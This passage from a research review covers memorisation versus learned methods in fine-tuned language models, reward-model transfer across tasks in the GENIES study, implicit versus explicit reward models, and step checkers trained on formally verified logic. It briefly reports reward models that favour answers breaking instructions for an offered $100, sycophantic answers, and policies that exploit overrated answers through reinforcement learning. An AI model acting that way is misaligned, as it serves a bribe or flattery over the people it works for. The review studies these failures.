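Xie, Huang and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama3-8B by recording its internal activity as it processed the 200 correct and 200 incorrect conclusions described earlier. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe's accuracy was nearly perfect at about the 14th or 15th layer in copies fine-tuned only on answers, but usually below 90% in the original model. For puzzles with more inhabitants, the probe's accuracy passed 85% at later layers, which suggests that those puzzles took more computation.

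The researchers measured the probe's accuracy on the same 400 conclusions they had used to train it. A probe with thousands of inputs can easily fit 400 examples, so the improvement over the original model is better evidence than the near-perfect accuracy. A reward model's score also comes from internal activity, so training a model to solve puzzles might give it information that a scorer could use, but the experiment did not test this.

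In another experiment, every training answer was wrong. The researchers reversed the roles of at least one inhabitant in each puzzle, choosing the number at random. Llama3-8B still improved on many puzzle sizes. Xie, Huang and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct, but if each possible number of reversals was equally likely, only 40% of the roles in a five-person answer would be correct on average. The model may have improved partly by learning the answer format rather than the logic.

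GPT-4o-mini improved after training on five-person puzzles when no more than half of the training answers were wrong. When all of them were wrong, it did not improve, and it became worse at smaller puzzles.

Faulty worked solutions did less damage. GPT-4o-mini's test accuracy rose even when every training solution had one step replaced with a step from another puzzle, or had its steps shuffled. The model learned more slowly and less successfully than with correct solutions, and shuffling the steps did more harm than replacing one. The final answers were still correct in both cases, so the model may have learned mostly from those.

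### How memorisation and a method can coexist

Training rewards anything that makes the given answers more probable, whether it is a general method that works for many puzzles or a memorised answer to one. A model can therefore learn a method that solves the easier puzzles and, with enough passes through the data, memorise answers to the ones it still gets wrong. This would explain why memorisation scores were higher for larger puzzles, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

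Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed one network both memorising answers and learning to solve problems. They trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. Since correct addition can't produce the wrong answers, the model had to memorise them. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and also got nearly all new additions right.

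Early in training, the model gave the correct sums even for the corrupted additions, although it had never seen the correct sums for these. It memorised the wrong sums later. The researchers decoded a provisional first digit from each layer of the trained model. At the second-to-last layer, this digit matched the first digit of the correct sum for about 50% of the corrupted additions and that of the memorised sum for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. On many of these additions, the model had computed the correct first digit before the memorised one replaced it.

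Du and colleagues also replaced some of the trained model's internal activity with activity from an earlier stage of training. This largely removed the memorised sums but left accuracy on new additions intact. Their models were small and did not write out any reasoning. Models can also memorise first, as in grokking, where they generalise long after memorising the training data. Still, the experiment shows that a network can memorise particular answers without losing a general method.

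A model with a high memorisation score may therefore still have learned a method. Suppose a model solves 95 out of 100 eight-person training puzzles, but only 45 of those 95 after a change to the logic. Its score is 0.50, but blind guessing would solve fewer than one of the 95 changed puzzles on average, so the model must have learned something useful, whether a partial method or a shortcut. The score measures how far its accuracy on the original puzzles overstates its ability on very similar ones.

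Xie, Huang and colleagues also tried to predict which solved puzzles a model would fail after a change. They report the AUC, the probability that a classifier correctly ranks a random pair of puzzles, one that the model fails after the change and one that it still solves. Chance is 0.5. Classifiers using the text of three-person puzzles, their solutions and the models' responses reached an AUC of about 0.63 for models trained on answers alone and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions. A classifier using Llama3-8B's internal activity reached 0.70. Whether a model depends on memorisation for a given puzzle is therefore partly predictable. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) identifies an internal feature whose absence accompanies poor performance on variations of familiar problems. Adjusting this feature while a model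 answered reduced its reasoning errors.

### Other uses of the score

Xie, Gao and colleagues used the memorisation score to compare two ways of training a solver on Knights and Knaves. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers raised the score quickly but improved test accuracy only slightly. Reinforcement learning improved test accuracy more and raised the score little.

The contrast may depend on the amount and source of the fine-tuning data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on other reasoning tasks. SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of sampled answers, including incorrect ones.

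Two papers use related measures on other kinds of text. *Autolearn* (2026) describes a "perturbation gap" that distinguishes memorising a passage's wording from learning its content. A larger gap can accompany real learning, so the paper doesn't treat it as harmful in itself. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method designed to increase memorisation. Accuracy on unseen items stayed about the same, but tests with altered inputs were inconclusive.

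### Four planning puzzles, four outcomes

Knights and Knaves training helped across puzzle sizes, but this doesn't happen with every puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* compares four planning puzzles:

- In Block World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.
- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
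- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

The experiment used two older pretrained language models, T5-small with 60 million parameters and GPT-2 with 124 million. Fine-tuning on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 taught them to predict the next position in a shortest solution. To solve a new puzzle, they made one move at a time, predicting each position from the previous one. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles they then solved.

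| Puzzle | T5, sizes 1–7 | T5, sizes 8–10 | GPT-2, sizes 1–7 | GPT-2, sizes 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block World | 97.27 | 81.00 | 24.55 | 0.00 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Checkers Jumping | 1.11 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| River Crossing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The small successes outside Block World are weak evidence that the models can solve puzzles. T5 solved one of nine held-out Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and that puzzle had one disk and needed one move. The only Checkers Jumping puzzles that either model solved started in the goal position.

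T5's accuracy on Block World fell gradually, from 84% at sizes 8 and 9 to 75% at size 10. The paper interprets this as a sign that T5 learned a rule rather than memorising. However, the larger puzzles did not need longer solutions. The shortest solution averaged 9.1 moves at size 7 and 8.4 at size 10, so the test shows that T5 could handle more blocks, not that it could plan further ahead. Tower of Hanoi is a much harder test of planning ahead, because seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

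Long solutions are difficult because a single mistake can ruin them. If a model makes each move correctly with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, its chance of completing L moves is

P(success) = (1 − ε)^L

With an error rate of 5% per move, the chance of success is 60% for ten moves but only about 0.15% for 127. Length can't explain all the failures, though. The River Crossing puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 have shortest solutions averaging only 3.5 moves, compared with 5.9 for Block World. The paper's explanation is that a legal Block World move depends only on the tops of two stacks, whereas River Crossing requires checking everyone's location. Tower of Hanoi also had only 42 puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 for both training and testing.

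T5 made few errors on familiar Block World sizes, either looping back to an earlier position or stopping too soon. GPT-2's failures at these sizes were mostly loops (81%), but 91% of its failures on larger Block World puzzles were illegal moves. It had apparently learned which moves were legal at familiar sizes, but not how to choose among them. Illegal moves also made up about 87% of both models' failures on Checkers Jumping. In River Crossing, they accounted for 63% of T5's failures at familiar sizes and 92% at larger ones.

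The paper attributes T5's advantage mainly to its architecture, which processes the current position and the goal together, while GPT-2 processes the position before it reaches the goal. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because without pretraining T5 solved none of the Block World puzzles, while GPT-2 solved 21.82% of those at familiar sizes. Pretraining on ordinary text enabled T5 to solve Block World puzzles, but it didn't help either model solve any River Crossing puzzles.

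## Reward models trained on one task and tested on another

The planning puzzles tested solvers on larger versions of puzzles they had trained on. A reward model often has to generalize further, because developers want to train it on tasks where they can tell good answers from bad ones and then use it on tasks where they can't. Nobody can directly measure its accuracy on those harder tasks, so Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used tasks with known answers as substitutes in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They trained reward models on one task and tested them on another, for 69 pairs of tasks, which they call distribution shifts.

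The reward models were built from LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of language models, and most of the results are for the version with 30 billion parameters. Current models are far more capable, so the percentages are best read as results for models of that period. Each reward model was trained on about 650 pairs of answers. Much of the data was synthetic. ChatGPT wrote 24 of the 68 datasets entirely and part of another 33, often only the worse answer in each pair. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 94% of the labels.

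The study has two groups of shifts. The "extreme" shifts change the subject, difficulty, language or format. For example, a model trained on Raven matrices is tested on US history. A Raven matrix is a grid of figures that follows hidden rules, and the solver works out which figure completes it. The "probing" shifts test whether a model has learned a wrong rule that happened to give the right answers in training.

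### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A reward model might do badly on Spanish questions because its training didn't transfer, or because the underlying language model knows little Spanish. Clymer and colleagues use two measures to separate these causes:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the model's accuracy on the test task after training on the other task. T, the "target-tuned capability", is the accuracy it reaches when it trains on the test task itself, using the best of several methods. Z is the accuracy of a rule that needs no training and picks whichever answer has the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

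perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions. Its elicitation was 87%, so T was about 97%. The study's scores for random guessing imply that Z was about 66%. Differential elicitation was therefore (84 − 66) / 97, or about 19%. Without any training, LLaMA would have achieved most of the 84% by choosing the answer to which it assigned the higher probability.

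Elicitation counts lucky guesses, so it isn't strictly a share of the questions that a model is able to answer. If T is 100%, a coin flip has an elicitation of 50%. T can also be misleading, because training on a few hundred examples may teach a model a new skill instead of drawing out one it already had. The seven-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 99% on hard ordering puzzles, such as finding the second-densest of seven materials, after training on them. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it learned a method specific to those puzzles.

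### Good results across subjects and difficulty levels

Elicitation on the extreme shifts averaged 85%. Models trained on ordinary Python reached 96% on problems in an altered version of the language. Training on easy Raven matrices gave 75% on much harder ones. Clymer and colleagues describe the 75% as accuracy in one place and as elicitation in another, but the two would be nearly equal if T was close to 100%, as it was on most shifts. Either way, chance is about 50%, so the model was roughly halfway between guessing and its best possible score.

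Training on puzzles helped less with other subjects. A reward model trained on Raven matrices and tested on US history was about 71% accurate, compared with 66% for the perplexity rule, so differential elicitation was only 5 percentage points.

Later research makes the easy-to-hard result look less general. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the items in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and trained language models on one level at a time. The models did worse as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, whether they had trained on easier or harder items. That study wasn't specifically about reward models. A reward model can also be useful without being very accurate. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which process reward models trained on easy mathematics were used to weight votes among sampled answers to harder problems. Accuracy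 was 8–10% higher than with an unweighted majority vote.

### An offer of $100 to disobey

One of the probing shifts tests whether a bribe changes a reward model's choice. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions often preferred the answer that broke the instruction. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and favoured common human misconceptions.

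Training on a single subject led to similar failures. The table shows some of LLaMA-30B's results as percentages, with the two measures calculated from S, Z and T.

| Training task | Test task | S | Z | T | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ignoring offers of a reward | 45.6 | 48.3 | 91.9 | 50 | −3 |
| US history | Giving unhelpful answers on request | 12.4 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 12 | −1 |
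| Python | Rejecting common misconceptions | 58.8 | 40.7 | 93.9 | 63 | 19 |
| Python | Giving wrong answers on request | 42.4 | 18.4 | 95.2 | 45 | 25 |
| Raven matrices | Avoiding a tempting error | 13.2 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 13 | −24 |
| Raven matrices | Resisting sycophancy | 94.4 | 51.6 | 96.8 | 98 | 44 |

The Raven-trained model scored 94.4% on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. But it scored only 13.2% on questions with a tempting wrong answer, which means it usually chose that answer. No one could have predicted either result from its accuracy on puzzles. The Python-trained model had a differential elicitation of 25% on requests for wrong answers, but its accuracy was below chance. The score is positive only because the perplexity rule did even worse.

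Elicitation averaged 53% on the probing shifts, close to guessing. Larger LLaMA models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Smaller and larger models mostly had trouble with the same shifts. Across all 69 shifts, LLaMA-7B's accuracy correlated at 0.90 with LLaMA-30B's.

### Near-perfect in training, near chance elsewhere

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, GENIES, and used it to compare training methods. Their standard method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the network's existing weights. Another method, prompt-tuning, trains only a set of extra inputs placed before the text.

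Mass Mean Shift leaves the network unchanged. It averages the model's internal activity over good answers and over bad ones, and uses the difference as a direction. Given two new answers, it picks the one whose activity points further in that direction. It uses the 48 attention heads (small components of the network) that best separate good answers from bad in the training task. Contrastive Representation Arithmetic is similar, but it uses a direction linked to whether a statement about the answer is true.

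| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Differential elicitation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% | 0.30 |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | 85% | 9% | 0.29 |
| LoRA | 94% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Lower perplexity, no training | 55% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Prompt-tuning | 84% | −1% | 0.34 |
| Random guessing | 50% | −1% | 0.01 |

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the 15 test tasks when the method learns from examples of those same tasks. Differential elicitation is measured after training on the other task in each pair. It can reach only about 48%, because the perplexity rule already gets about half the items right. Converted back into accuracy, the averages are roughly 55% for LoRA and 63% for Mass Mean Shift. LoRA was the best method in the table when the training and test tasks matched, but it was only slightly better than chance when they differed.

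Almost all of Mass Mean Shift's advantage over LoRA comes from two of the 15 shifts. On the other 13, both methods average about 10%. Across all 15, the study's figures for individual shifts average about 8% for LoRA and 14.5% for Mass Mean Shift, slightly higher than its headline figures.

One of those two shifts concerns length. The better answer is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in testing. LoRA's differential elicitation was 0%, compared with 52% for guessing, so it almost never chose correctly. Mass Mean Shift scored 63%, or about 60% accuracy, so it did not consistently prefer shorter answers, but it did not clearly learn the right rule either. The other shift is a sycophancy test, on which Mass Mean Shift scored 23% and LoRA −10%. Mass Mean Shift was close to or below chance on six of the 15 shifts.

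Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Random guessing has almost none, because a guesser who claims 50% confidence is right half the time. LoRA's calibration error of 0.37 means its confidence was typically off by dozens of percentage points, so a developer couldn't rely on that confidence to flag unfamiliar items.

Including a few examples of the test task in the training data sometimes fixed the failure. Replacing six of the 650 training examples sharply improved accuracy on the sycophancy test. On the length shift, the model kept choosing short answers even when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones. It may have memorised those examples instead of unlearning its preference for short answers.

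### Do reward models prefer predictable text?

Across the 69 shifts, the trained model tended to do well where the perplexity rule did well (r = 0.7), and the two often failed on the same items. They agreed on 70% of test items, while the trained model was right on only 66%, so it was better at predicting which answer was more likely under LLaMA than at the task it was trained for. Differences in T can't explain this, because T had almost no correlation with accuracy.

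The result is surprising because reward models have no explicit, built-in preference for predictable text. The final layer starts with random values, and reversing the training labels would reverse the scores. The simplest explanation is that the model learns to use low perplexity as a shortcut for identifying the better answer. The better answer had the lower perplexity in 78% of training items for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones, so the shortcut would have worked fairly well in training.

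Clymer and colleagues tested this explanation and found little support for it. If models learned the shortcut from their training data, they should have relied on it more when it worked better on that data, but the relationship was weak (r = 0.2). The researchers also trained models on tasks where the better answer was usually the less predictable one. Those models should have learned to prefer unpredictable answers, producing a negative correlation on new tasks, but the correlation disappeared instead. However, many of these tasks were very narrow, and their correct answers often shared the same words, so the models may have learned to favor those words instead.

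Their alternative explanation is that pretraining makes some features easier to detect. A model trained on a lot of internet text may readily detect whether an answer sounds helpful or agreeable, and such answers also tend to be predictable. They consider their evidence for this weak.

Newer studies confirm that perplexity matters, but they do not show that it explains everything. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), three models that checked mathematics solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong if its perplexity was high. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined language models used as judges to compare answers in different languages. It found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity differences and preferences, so perplexity differences account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even at the same perplexity difference, a judge was more likely to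 choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

Researchers also disagree about how much of a reward model's bias comes from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma favoured different values, and that these differences matched differences in the original language models' word probabilities. The pattern remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models on the same data. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that base models had distinct preferences before reward training but similar ones afterwards, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from the reward training data.

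The two studies measured different biases, so both may be right. Preference training can replace an inherited bias only if the data is relevant to that bias. A few thousand logic puzzles contain almost no information about honesty, tone or bribes, so a reward model trained on them would probably keep its inherited preferences about those things.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

A language model's probabilities can themselves serve as a reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model to make preferred answers more probable, without a separate scorer. The trained model then defines a score for any answer y to a question x:

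r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β is a constant. If β is 0.01 and an answer becomes ten times as probable, its score rises by 0.023. Researchers call a model used this way an implicit reward model, and they call a model that scores answers with an added linear layer an explicit reward model.

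Implicit reward models often do worse than explicit ones. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO-trained model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 55.4%, while an explicit reward model of the same size and base averaged 64.7%. But these two models were trained on different data. Razin and colleagues controlled for this by training both types from the same language models on the same pairs.

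Razin and colleagues first tested a popular explanation, that an implicit reward model is at a disadvantage because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models on 1,000 examples of the Hamiltonian-cycle puzzles described earlier. The implicit model identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more often than the explicit model, but it could not produce any valid routes itself. The researchers also proved that a model can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while its chance of producing a right answer grows by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If β and δ are both 0.01, a one-in-a-million chance can stay below three in a million.

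Their own explanation concerns how each type learns from a training pair. If the network's internal representations stay fixed, one update to an explicit model changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h represents the new question and answer, and h⁺ and h⁻ represent the training question with its better and worse answers. The score rises if the new answer's representation is more like the better answer's, even if they share no words. The update to an implicit model also depends on which tokens the answers share. It can lower the score of an answer that means the same as the better one but uses different words.

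In a small synthetic task, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 statements to prefer replies that agreed over replies that disagreed, using four hand-written phrasings of each. Both types were perfect on the phrasings they had seen. On new phrasings, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement almost always when the wording changed.

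The next table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on 2,000 chat pairs or 1,000 mathematics pairs. It separates the programming and chat results that the 50.5% average at the start of this report combined.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1 | 72.0 |
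| Mathematics | New pairs from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Programming | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| Mathematics | Chat, original and altered | 48.1 | 46.1 |

Explicit models handled changes in wording much better than implicit models did, but not changes of subject. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 73.7% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs and the explicit models scored 51.3%, but the two types were almost level on RewardMATH, at 59.3% and 59.4%. The implicit models' lead on RewardBench may come from the formatting clue described earlier, which those pairs contain, rather than from better mathematical judgement. After training on mathematics, neither type did better than chance on chat, so a developer can't fix that failure by switching from one to the other.

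### Newer reward models and narrow data

Some newer reward models produce their judgments as text. In the simplest version, a developer asks a language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and colleagues trained models of this type on the same mathematics pairs. These models averaged 56.3% accuracy on chat and programming, compared with 50.5% for the usual explicit models.

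Generative reward models can also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues collect comparisons between these models and standard scorers built on the same language models. Both kinds of model chose among 32 sampled answers to questions outside their training distribution. On a broad set of exam questions, the generative models chose a correct answer 56.1% of the time, and the standard scorers 53.0%. On advanced physics questions, the rates were about 73% and 64%.

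Written verdicts don't guarantee transfer, however. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes generative reward models trained on three specialist domains and then tested on chat. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains lowered accuracy on chat from 59.4% to 58.1%. The paper's method, which trains a separate specialist for each domain and then teaches one model to imitate all of them token by token, raised it to 61.0%. On a set of creative-writing pairs, however, the resulting model scored 65.0%, compared with 67.7% for the model trained on the mixture.

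Transfer seems to depend more on how closely the training and test subjects are related than on the type of scorer. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a process reward model trained on mathematics remained useful in physics and chemistry, but its performance declined significantly in psychology and history. Unlike most history answers, physics solutions contain equations and calculations like those in the training data.

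### Choosing an answer and producing one

All of these experiments test whether a model can choose between supplied answers, which is weak evidence of whether it can produce a good one, as the Hamiltonian-cycle puzzles showed. A model that chooses badly won't necessarily produce bad answers either. Clymer and colleagues note that their results may not apply to models that generate text, because they tested only reward models.

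A developer could use a reward model that transfers well to train a policy on the new task, but the reward model would need to be reliable in the worst case, not only on average. Pairwise accuracy is an average over fixed pairs, and most pairs in GENIES contrast a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one. A policy may write answers that are all subtly wrong, and reinforcement learning can steer it towards the few that the reward model overrates.

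Even when no policy is trained, pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a reward model chooses the best of many sampled answers. Liu and colleagues report correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 between this ability and scores on pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench.

People can also judge all the GENIES tasks, so a reward model could do well on every shift by imitating human judgement. Such a model would still fail where human judgement is wrong, which matters because the experiment was motivated by tasks too hard for people to check.

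## Step checkers trained on formally verified logic

Programs that check proofs can label reasoning steps without human judgement. They work only on formal logic and formal mathematics, so a reward model trained on their labels is useful for ordinary questions only if it transfers. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that it can. Its method, FoVer, trains process reward models to spot errors in formal proofs. The trained models then chose better solutions to several kinds of question written in ordinary English.

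### How a program marks each step

Half of the training data comes from FLDx2, a set of synthetic logic problems in which the solver must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a list of facts. The language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write step-by-step solutions in logical symbols. The program Z3, which tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then marks every step.

Suppose the facts are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", and the hypothesis is C. The model's first step concludes B from A and "if A then B". Z3 finds no case in which both are true and B is false, so the step is correct. The model's next step concludes C from B and "if A then B". Z3 finds a case in which both are true and C is false, so it marks the step as an error. C does follow from the facts, but the model cited the wrong rule.

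The other half of the data comes from grade-school word problems. Qwen rewrites each problem as a theorem for Isabelle, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. The quantities in the problem become assumptions, and a proposed answer becomes the statement to prove. Qwen then writes a proof. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the researchers check one step at a time. They replace the other steps' proofs with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept those steps without checking them.

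Both programs check each step assuming the earlier steps are right, so a step that follows from a false one still counts as correct. Isabelle also can't check whether a theorem matches the original word problem. One published example calculates a person's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 years to their current age. The labels on that proof can be accurate even though the calculation makes no sense as an answer to the question.

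The finished dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, 20,000 from each kind of problem. Half of the steps are errors that the models made themselves, which avoids the artificial mistakes a program might insert. Labelling is also fast. Z3 checked all the logic data in under ten minutes, and Isabelle took about three seconds per step.

The process reward model is one of the same two language models, fine-tuned to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. Its score r for a step is the probability of "correct" when these are the only two options. Training minimises the average of

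−ln r for a correct step, and −ln(1 − r) for an incorrect one

To choose among several solutions, the model scores every step and rates each solution by its lowest step score. In one scheduling question, Sarah was at work from 11am to 2pm, and a sampled solution concluded that this was the only time she could have visited an art show. Llama scored that step 0.94 before training and 0.06 afterwards.

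### Results before and after training

Kamoi and colleagues tested the models with Best-of-7 on twelve sets of questions in ordinary language. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct. "Before" refers to the same language model when it was instructed to check steps but not trained to do so.

| Questions | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
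| Logic (2 tests) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (2 tests) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Academic subjects without mathematics (1 test) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Scheduling, object tracking and word sorting (3 tests) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Over all twelve tests, Llama's average rose from 57.0% to 60.5% and Qwen's from 62.6% to 63.9%. Llama's largest gains were on tasks unlike the training data. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that judge sentences by shallow cues such as shared words, Llama's score rose from 69.2% to 81.2%. Five of Llama's gains on individual tests were statistically significant, but none of Qwen's were. The larger tests used samples of 250 questions, so Llama's improvement from 4.0% to 5.2% on AIME competition problems means three more correct answers.

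The models improved much more at judging individual steps. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked where each solution first goes wrong. On this benchmark, the AUC, here the probability that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Yet Qwen improved by only 1.4 points at choosing mathematics solutions. Judging steps better can't help when all seven solutions are wrong, as they probably are for most AIME problems, or when all seven are right.

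### Better checking or a familiar format?

The untrained models had never worked as step checkers, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to the task. An unfamiliar layout might make an untrained model rank steps badly, and practice with any kind of checking data could fix that. Only learning to say "incorrect" more often would not improve either measure, because lowering every score in the same way leaves their order unchanged.

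Checkers trained on mathematics help separate the two explanations, because they have practiced checking without seeing any formal logic. Kamoi and colleagues tested two, both built on Llama 3.1 8B and using almost the same input format. On the six tests outside logic and mathematics, untrained Llama averages 62.4%, the two mathematics-trained checkers 63.9% and 65.1%, and the FoVer checker 67.7%. Practice at checking could therefore account for about half of FoVer's gain on these tests, but probably not all of it.

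The same comparison is less clear for Qwen. Untrained Qwen averages 64.0% on the six tests and FoVer raises this to 64.9%, while three mathematics-trained checkers score between 62.7% and 63.7%. Two of these three started from Qwen's specialised mathematics model, so they differ from the FoVer checker in more than their training labels.

Since half of the FoVer data is based on grade-school mathematics, the ProcessBench results alone can't show that training on logic transfers to mathematics. The researchers also trained Llama on each half separately and evaluated it on five of the twelve tests.

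| Training data | School mathematics | Logic | HANS | Scheduling | Object tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 39.2 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Formal logic | 86.8 | 46.0 | 75.2 | 96.8 | 92.4 |
| Formal mathematics | 90.4 | 44.0 | 76.8 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Both | 88.4 | 41.2 | 81.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 |

Training on formal logic alone improved every result except school mathematics, which fell slightly. In this experiment, the benefit of synthetic logic therefore transferred to quite different language tasks, but not to the arithmetic of word problems. Training on both kinds of data gave the best results on the three tasks that resembled neither kind, but worse results on logic than training on logic alone.

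Llama did about as well after training on 10,000 randomly chosen steps as on all 40,000. This suggests that the training mostly elicits an ability the language model already has, as in the GENIES experiments, and a more capable model may need it less. On the same five tests, FoVer raised the average by 5.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, by 2.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.7 for the newer Qwen 3 4B, which started at 86.5%.

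A more direct control would train the same model on the same steps with the labels shuffled. The model would get the same practice with the format but learn nothing about which steps are valid, so any remaining improvement would have to come from the format. Choosing the training settings without looking at ordinary-language tasks would also help. Kamoi and colleagues chose among four learning rates by comparing results on a set of informal mathematics problems and two logic tasks from the same collection as the scheduling test. These problems were not test questions, but they resemble the test questions more than the formal training data does.

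Formal training also made the checkers stricter. When a solution rounded 5.444... to 5.44, the FoVer version of Llama lowered its score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68, although the rounding was harmless. A proof checker rejects even harmless approximations, and the reward model may have learned the same standard.

Kamoi and colleagues suggest that checkers transfer more easily than solvers because a checker answers "correct" or "incorrect" whether a step is in symbols or in English. A solver trained on symbolic proofs learns to write symbolic proofs, which can disrupt its answers to ordinary questions. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a solver on the same data.

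### One inserted error and its consequences

FoVer collects mistakes that language models make, whereas Chi and Wang's program, described earlier, inserts its own into correct proofs.

Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true, exactly one of B and C is true, and A is false. The correct proof shows that B is true, and then that C is false. The program might treat "exactly one" as "both or neither" in the first step, which makes B false. It then applies the second rule correctly to that result and derives that C is true.

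Chi and Wang label both of these steps as wrong because everything after the first error depends on it, whereas FoVer would label the second step as correct. If the lowest step score determines the solution's score, both conventions give the solution a low score, but they train a reward model on different definitions of a wrong step.

The 20,000 training examples contain 11 types of error, and 54% of them come from three confusions between "and", "or", "exactly one" and "both or neither". Another 6% are valid steps that repeat an earlier conclusion in the proof. A checker that learned to penalise repetition could mark down a policy that restates a result for clarity.

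The table compares the earlier results with other ways of choosing among the eight sampled answers. Each figure is the average percentage of correct answers across seven tests of reasoning in ordinary language.

| Method of choosing | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without checker training | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Majority vote | 57.4 | 54.0 |
| Better of two mathematics-trained checkers | 57.5 | 61.0 |
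| Checker trained on inserted errors | 59.1 | 61.5 |
| Perfect choice | 86.0 | 80.0 |

The mathematics-trained checkers scored 4.7 and 4.3 points higher than the untrained models without seeing any of the logic data, so training on inserted errors added only 1.6 and 0.5 points beyond other checker training. All the methods also fell far short of perfect selection.

The Llama checker's lead over the majority vote is doubtful. On the scheduling test, the reported scores are 72.0% for the vote and 60.4% for a perfect choice among the samples, which is impossible because voting can only select an answer that is among the samples. On the other six tests, the checker and the vote are almost level, at about 59.5% and 59%. Qwen's checker has a clear lead over the vote.

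Untrained Llama scored 41.2% on the scheduling test in this experiment and 90.4% in Kamoi and colleagues' experiment. The task setups must have been very different, so comparing gains within each experiment is safer than comparing scores between them.

### A low score on mathematics

Chi and Wang also tested whether their logic data helped Llama find errors in mathematics. They used ProcessBench, but required the checker to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The benchmark's F1 score combines a, the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds the first error, with b, the share of correct solutions that it accepts:

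F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

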